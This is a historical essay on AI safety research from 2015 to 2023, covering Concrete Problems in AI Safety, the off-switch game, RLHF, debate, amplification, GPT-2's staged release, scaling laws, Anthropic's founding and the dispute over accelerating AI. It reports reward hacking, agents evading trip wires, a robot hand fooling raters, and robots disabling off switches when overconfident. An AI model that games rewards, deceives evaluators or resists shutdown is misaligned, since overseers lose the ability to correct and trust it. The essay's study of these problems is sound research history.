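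The asteroid comparison addresses the objection about timing but only partly addresses Ng's other point, that he did not yet know how to do useful work on the problem. Astronomers who find an asteroid can measure its size and orbit, and engineers can start designing something to deflect it, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like inside. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint about MIRI in 2012, and the comparison does not address that either. The best reply was to find problems that researchers could work on with the systems they had.

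### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to do this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory. Several knew the older debate well. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013, and Paul Christiano had attended MIRI's first workshop.

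"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Many of its examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a numerical reward. The paper describes five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

The first problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is avoiding negative side effects. A robot whose reward depends only on how fast it cleans may knock over a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A general penalty for changing the environment also fails, because the robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead penalize only differences from what would have happened if the robot had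 done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box.

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Simpler systems had already done this. An evolutionary algorithm that had to design a circuit to keep time produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. As one defence, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests leaving a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and stopping the system if it exploits the loophole. According to the paper, though, a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it and do harm less obviously.

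Scalable oversight concerns goals that take too much time or effort to check often. A cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, without asking about every object. The ideal reward might be how pleased the owner would be after inspecting the office for hours, but in training the designer has to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes showing the agent its true reward only occasionally and having it learn which of these signals predict that reward. A first test could be a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, in which the program sees its reward in only a tenth of the rounds, followed by tests on Atari games.

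The fourth problem, safe exploration, arises because a learning system has to try things. The robot can usefully try different ways to mop, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules work only for dangers they know about in advance.

The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it is used in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash pets there with soap. The danger is greater when the system doesn't detect the change. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognition, where programs trained on clear recordings transcribed noisy speech incorrectly but with high confidence.

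A machine learning researcher could work on any of these problems without believing in superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that invoking extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could lead to speculation that "lack[s] precision". They connected each problem to existing research and proposed experiments that a graduate student could begin at once. MIRI's mathematics had put off some strong researchers, but someone who already trained agents to play video games could understand *Concrete Problems* in an afternoon.

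*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) into small simulated worlds for testing agents. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward, but did badly on the tests where that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The cleaning robot used as an example in the 2016 paper still appears in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long survey of the subject.

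The approach had drawbacks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly proposes experiments on agents too simple to deceive anyone, so success on them is weak evidence about a treacherous turn. The paper also predicts that better oversight methods would improve reinforcement learning in general. This gave researchers who didn't care about safety a reason to help, but it meant that some safety work would also advance capabilities, which later became a serious dispute within the field.

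### Berkeley and the off switch

In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with colleagues there and at other universities. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the center of about $5.6 million over five years. Russell thought it was a mistake to build AI in the usual way, by giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can, because any error in the objective becomes more dangerous as the machine improves. He wanted machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

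The centre's best-known early result applies this to the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a robot that has a positive reason to leave its switch alone. MIRI researchers had already studied the problem, but their best result was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and shutting itself down.

The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximize the action's value to the human, which only the human knows. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

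| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 because a well-informed human permits the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. The incentive to defer, which the paper writes as Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative:

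Δ = 6 − max(2, 0) = 4.

A robot that disabled its switch would give up these 4 points. It gains them because the human's decision reveals whether the action is good.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting and deferring are then both worth 10, so Δ is zero. The robot expects to learn nothing from the human, so it has no reason to keep the switch. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9, so Δ falls to −1 and the robot does better by disabling the switch. If the robot is certain but wrong, the human then has no way to correct it.

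Human mistakes matter less when the robot is unsure. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, with *p* at least one half, and let *e* be the chance that the human makes the wrong decision in either case. In this example deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so

Δ = 10(1 − *p* − *e*).

The robot prefers to defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is (*e* < 1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.6, it will defer to a human who is wrong almost 40% of the time. If it becomes 95% confident, it will disable the switch for a human who is wrong 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

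The result therefore depends on the robot having the right amount of uncertainty, which someone has to build in. A robot with too little will ignore correction, and one with too much is of little use. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about human preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch first, then learn more and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analysed the game with humans of limited rationality and found that uncertainty is necessary, but may not be sufficient, for the robot to leave its off switch enabled. In 2016 no one knew how to train a neural network to have accurate uncertainty about what people value, so the game described a desirable property more than a way to build it.

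### OpenAI

Some of the people most worried about AI decided to build it. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale, but Musk did not trust one company with so much power.

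In December 2015 Altman and Musk announced OpenAI with Greg Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher who left Google to direct the research. Musk and Sutskever had attended the Puerto Rico conference that January. OpenAI began as a nonprofit so it could try to benefit humanity without having to earn a return for investors. Its backers pledged $1 billion, though it received only a fraction of that. The founders promised to publish most of their research and share their code. Musk argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no single person or company could dominate the rest.

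Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular in the rationalist community, objected within a week in an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that spreading the technology widely makes sense if the main danger is a bad person controlling a superintelligence. But if the main danger is that nobody can control it, openness gives careless developers the same design as careful ones, and the careless ones can finish first by skipping the safety work. He also argued that Musk's plan assumes many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check, which fails if one improves so quickly that it leaves the others behind. Bostrom raised a similar concern in a 2016 paper on openness, arguing that sharing results would keep competitors close together, so whoever was ahead would have less time to work on safety.

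OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness than its name suggested. In January 2016 Sutskever discussed Alexander's essay in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the results, which did not require sharing the science. He added that sharing everything was useful for recruiting for the time being. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its original purpose.

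## 2017 to 2020: safety teams at AI companies and their first experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments for other researchers to try. From 2017 to 2020, safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind ran experiments of this kind. They trained neural networks, whereas MIRI had proved theorems. Some people were involved in both efforts, including Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first workshop and joined OpenAI in 2017. Shane Legg of DeepMind had long thought that safety work needed a concrete design, and he now had designs to work with. MIRI continued its own research but decided in 2018 to keep most of it private.

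The two teams published their first joint work in June 2017. The companies were rivals, but Leike, Martic and Legg wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative" so that good practices would spread.

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and for most tasks nobody knows how to write one. It is unclear, for example, how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings. But people can often recognize a good result when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to teach a program the reward. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three parts that run at the same time:

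1. An agent acts in a simulated world or a video game. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number, so that the clips people prefer have higher totals.
3. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's numbers as its reward. As its behaviour changes, the person compares new clips.

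The second step needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. If the reward model gives the two clips totals of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

*P*(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

For totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one will win.

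Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. People make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of choosing clip 1 from 0.73 to about 0.71.

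The reward model did most of the scoring, so people had to compare less than 1% of what the agent did. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, so the method was already cheap enough for ordinary research.

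The best-known demonstration was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

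In another test, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold itself in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, and the people judging the clips approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

A different failure occurred in Pong when people gave feedback only at the start of training. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and hit the ball back and forth in endless rallies. The reward model had to predict rewards for situations that nobody had judged, and the agent found some where the prediction was too high. Continued feedback can correct such errors, but it would not have helped with the robot hand, because the people giving it were themselves mistaken and would have kept rewarding the trick.

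The experiment also showed that the field was far from building the robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, which can measure its own uncertainty about human preferences. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called these differences a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

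### Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors

RLHF works only if people can tell which behaviour is better. The researchers knew to add the white lines because they had noticed the trick, but an AI that designs a transit system or writes a proof thousands of pages long could make mistakes that no human would find. In 2018 the two safety teams published three proposals for using AI to help people judge an AI's work.

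*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system, Alice, might say Alaska and the other, Bob, might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point on which the debate ends, rather than everything about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

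Debate can help a judge settle mathematical questions that the judge could not answer alone. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but can ask her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep splitting the disputed range in half, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes, debate could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games, even if the judge can do only quick calculations.

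Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar had to name its false digit in advance; without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made the task easier than judging an argument.

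Another gap in the theory was that the honest debater might need to do an exponential amount of work to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions of debate in which a manageable amount of work is enough, even against a dishonest debater who can do far more.

Tests of debate with language models have given mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.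 This is disappointing because, in theory, debate gets its power from many rounds.

Human judges benefit from debate, but they can also be misled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches with padding, jargon or bad logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The study used only rewritten debates that had already swayed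 at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rewriting may be smaller.

An AI trained to win debates would have a reason to learn these tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and it stayed near that level as training continued. The critic needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time against a judge biased toward length. This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, though it comes from problems with answers that the researchers could check.

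The second proposal, amplification, breaks a hard question into easier ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) imagine a person who answers a question by giving parts of it to several copies of an AI and combining their replies. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself. Copies of the improved AI help the person with harder questions, and the process repeats. In one of five toy tests, the AI had to say where an item would end up after the same shuffle was repeated up to 64 times. A question about 64 shuffles can be split into two questions about 32. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network that saw the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person, so the tests gave no evidence on whether people can divide up real problems, as the researchers acknowledged.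 Many of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on amplification.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extended RLHF with a method called recursive reward modelling. People use RLHF to train assistants for simple tasks, and those assistants help them judge an agent that does a harder one. For example, training an AI to write a fantasy novel with RLHF alone would require someone to read and rate every draft. Assistants could help by summarizing the plot, following the characters' development and checking the grammar, which are all easier than writing the novel. The approach assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. It could fail if small mistakes by one generation of assistants cause larger ones in the next, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues left open whether this would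 happen.

Researchers have tested amplification and recursive reward modelling far less than debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists both among the proposals that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. This seems a little harsh, since in 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing passages and then summarizing the summaries. Researchers have also tested the basic step of recursive reward modelling, in which AI helps a person find faults. Elasky and colleagues cite studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critiques also included some flaws that didn't exist. Nobody has shown that many such steps can build on one another without the errors growing.

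### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", because of concerns about malicious uses such as mass-produced fake news. OpenAI published larger versions over the following months, so that it could look for misuse before each release.

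OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model clearly broke its promise to share research and code, and it divided AI researchers. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied on social media for the truth more than they ever had. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because few people had argued that side carefully, but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. Others accused the company of seeking publicity. Scientists also complained that they couldn't check the results without the code and training details.

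In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University reproduced the model OpenAI had withheld, though neither had a background in language modelling. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same, some of which also chose a staged release. The company had found no malicious uses of the versions it had published. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Others had released larger models by then, but OpenAI wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for future developers.

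Finding no misuse did not settle the argument, because we would expect that result both if the caution worked and if GPT-2 was never dangerous. The copies are more informative. They suggest that one company's restraint could gain about six months at most when the method was public and the computing affordable. Five years later, Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director, warned that governments rarely give up powers once they have them, but he still wanted governments to monitor what AI can do and how it affects society (quoted in Willison, 2024).

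GPT-2 looked harmless by the standards of later models, and people often cited it as a false alarm. People compared it to a new case in 2026, when Anthropic at first held back Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that this time there was evidence of danger, since the model had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic still released a model of the same class to the public that June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

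### Scaling laws and GPT-3

GPT-2 used much the same design as its predecessor but was about ten times larger. In January 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured what such growth achieves. They trained many language models of different sizes and recorded each one's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts the next word better. As long as the models had enough data and training, the loss *L* fell smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

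*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076).

A model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower, and one a hundred times larger has a loss about 30% lower. Similar laws held for the amount of text and computing. The gains shrink as models grow, since each further 16% reduction requires a model ten times larger, but the researchers saw no sign of the trend ending.

OpenAI tested this in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The loss stayed close to the predicted line. More surprisingly, GPT-3 could often do a task without further training when given a few examples in plain text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple code, though it hadn't been trained specifically for these tasks. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the sums right.

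Many researchers responded by shortening their timelines, their forecasts of when AI would match or pass human abilities. In 2015 Andrew Ng had argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and nobody can predict when someone will invent those. If larger versions of existing models were enough, progress would depend mainly on how many computer chips companies could afford. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a forecast on roughly this basis, estimating how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy and when someone could afford it. Her median estimate was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because of what language models could already do.

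The scaling laws did not establish any of these dates, because they predict a model's loss, and there is no formula for the loss a model would need to do a scientist's job. The loss improved gradually between the two versions of GPT-3, for example, but their arithmetic improved a great deal. This was worrying in itself for safety researchers, because a company could know in advance roughly how well its next model would predict text without knowing what the model would be able to do.

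GPT-3 also changed what safety researchers worked on. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had to test debate with pixels, but now there were models that could argue in words. OpenAI had already applied RLHF to language in 2019, using GPT-2. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else. In 2020 the company used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and people preferred their summaries to ones written by humans. Companies later used the same method to turn language models into commercial chatbots.

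*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) described a young field without a conference of its own, in which some researchers wanted to learn human preferences with enormous amounts of data and computing and others wanted to refine the theory of rational choice. The first group had the advantage of existing systems and included some of the people who had built them. Tom Brown, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, was first author of the GPT-3 paper. Dario Amodei, who had worked on both papers, left OpenAI at the end of 2020.

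## 2021 and 2022: Anthropic, ChatGPT and the dispute over speeding up AI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving (OpenAI, 2020). Early in 2021 he and several colleagues founded Anthropic to study AI safety on large language models they would build themselves. At the end of 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, a method that Christiano, Amodei and others had developed as safety research. Within months Google and Microsoft were competing to add chatbots to their search engines, and some safety researchers concluded that their own field had helped to start this competition.

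### The split from OpenAI

At least eleven former OpenAI employees were at Anthropic in 2021, including Amodei's sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy at OpenAI (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of MIRI and DeepMind, led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021), about 75 times MIRI's income in its 2013 fundraising year. Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

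In the 2021 announcement, Amodei described Anthropic's goal as research that "will let us build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and did not mention a quarrel. He later explained the split in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. In a 2025 interview, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the first belief but did not seem to take the need for care seriously. The Decoder reported that he also told an interviewer he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity.

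The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarizes a less flattering account by the journalist Keach Hagey. According to Hagey, Amodei tried to keep Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, away from the language models, and felt sidelined when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Both accounts could be true, since people who distrust a colleague's motives have a reason to fight him for control. But Amodei gave all of his explanations while running a competitor to OpenAI.

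### The case for building frontier models

Shane Legg argued in 2008 that nobody could solve safety without a concrete design to work on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the stronger claim that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives people successfully, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Methods such as debate don't work on small models at all. Researchers also have to learn how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be dangerous, only experiments on them will convince anyone.

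Experience supports the point about methods. Irving and colleagues had to test debate with image pixels in 2018, and Christiano later admitted that he had expected debate to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 and was wrong by a factor of about 100. The argument shows that safety researchers need access to large models, but founding a company to build and sell them is only one way to get that access. In 2021, founding a company may have been the only practical way, because OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 but not examine or freely retrain it.

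Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the development of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research until competitors had nearly caught up. Amodei told CFR that the company delayed the release by about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay had real commercial costs. The release of ChatGPT during that period started the race.

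In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objected that the essay does not discuss incentives. The founders, investors and employees would all gain from moving faster, so a promise not to do so needs a long justification. The objection has held up well. By 2024 Anthropic was releasing models that it presented as better than its competitors'. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reports that a researcher who resigned that September accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence.

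### Three nonprofits

Other researchers founded organizations that did not sell AI. Redwood Research started in 2021 by trying to build a language model that would continue any story without ever describing an injury to a person. This artificial task stood in for situations in which even one failure would be unacceptable. The researchers trained a second model to recognize continuations in which someone got hurt, so that the system could reject them.

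Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on theory. Its first major problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge, resembles the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a camera shows the diamond in place. A thief may have tampered with the camera, and the AI may have information that reveals this. If people train the AI by rewarding answers that look right to them, it can learn to report what someone watching the camera would believe. ARC looked for a training method that would make the AI report the information it has instead. ARC also set up a team to test models for dangerous abilities, and in December 2023 that team became a separate nonprofit, METR.

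Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. It does research and tries to enlarge the field through an online course, a fellowship for philosophers and a computing cluster that other safety researchers can use. Universities could rarely afford enough computing to experiment on large models, so the cluster addressed part of the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for existing.

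### InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train it to follow users' requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked several responses to the same request, and these rankings served the same purpose as the comparisons of video clips in 2017. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers.

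The contractors preferred responses from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given a few examples of the task. On tasks such as summarizing, where a response should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses than GPT-3, but it was no less biased.

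The small model was better than the large one at following requests, though it had no more knowledge. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote a mock dialogue about enlightenment and smelly feet. The largest InstructGPT model tried to answer, but it accepted the premise and wrote that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their contractors had rewarded cautious answers, which taught the model to hedge. In 2023, Amodei used the same question to demonstrate Claude, which recognized it as a joke.

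InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. A model that does what its user wants is aligned in one sense, but it can be more dangerous if the user means harm. InstructGPT's training reflected the preferences of a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

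The final stage of InstructGPT's training took 60 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was a better investment than building larger models. They had also worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that would discourage companies from using a safety method. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but mixing some of the original next-word training back in removed most of the loss. This was good news for people who wanted companies to adopt safety methods, and it also meant that a safety team had found a way to make OpenAI's product much more attractive with relatively little computing.

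### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano described how OpenAI came to use RLHF in its products. He never expected RLHF to be enough for very capable systems and wanted to build on it with amplification and debate. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it was impractical even to train on expensive human judgements. After early experiments with language models, his team improved the method until it seemed ready for commercial use, and some of its members began applying it to OpenAI's products.

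In late November 2022 OpenAI updated its GPT-3 models using RLHF, and a few days later it released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could talk to a similar model. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

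Critics within the field could point to a long history of warnings about powerful AI also promoting it. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, and OpenAI's founders had cited the dangers of AI as a reason to build it. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many of OpenAI's people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start the company.

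Some safety researchers had pushed for larger models themselves. After GPT-2, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build a much bigger model as fast as possible, then hold it back while they made it safe. Several colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but he prevailed and got 10,000 of the best chips available. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had co-written the scaling laws paper, which showed every competitor how much a larger model would improve performance. Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on debate, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for scaling up language models.

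In his essay, Christiano defended RLHF against this charge. He argued that researchers cannot make progress on hard alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions and seen how they fail. He also argued that others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable, and that simpler methods, such as imitating good examples, worked nearly as well. He compared making AI worse at following instructions in order to slow it down to making tax forms more painful to fill out so that voters will oppose new taxes. He thought that part of any delay would be lost later, because if people underestimate AI for longer, investment comes later but grows faster. That would leave less time to study nearly dangerous systems, and he expected most of the useful safety work to happen in that period.

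He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on early language models and RLHF, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory that had set up RLHF for its products.

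Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total of that size. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT could have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does. He gave RLHF at least half of the credit for ChatGPT's effect, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI closer by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Both men were guessing, since neither had a way to measure the effect. Habryka worried even more that Google and Microsoft had entered the race, because more competitors make it harder to slow down or regulate AI development.

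The evidence on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is mixed. Christiano had seen comparisons in which OpenAI's models with and without RLHF differed only modestly, and he thought the free chat website explained more of the success. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney and was hostile to some users. One commenter argued that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and that the result showed a company could not sell a chatbot made that way. This account of the training was a guess, and another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. A third suggestion, which fits most of these observations, is that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does a lot to prevent terrible ones, which companies care about when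 they decide what to release.
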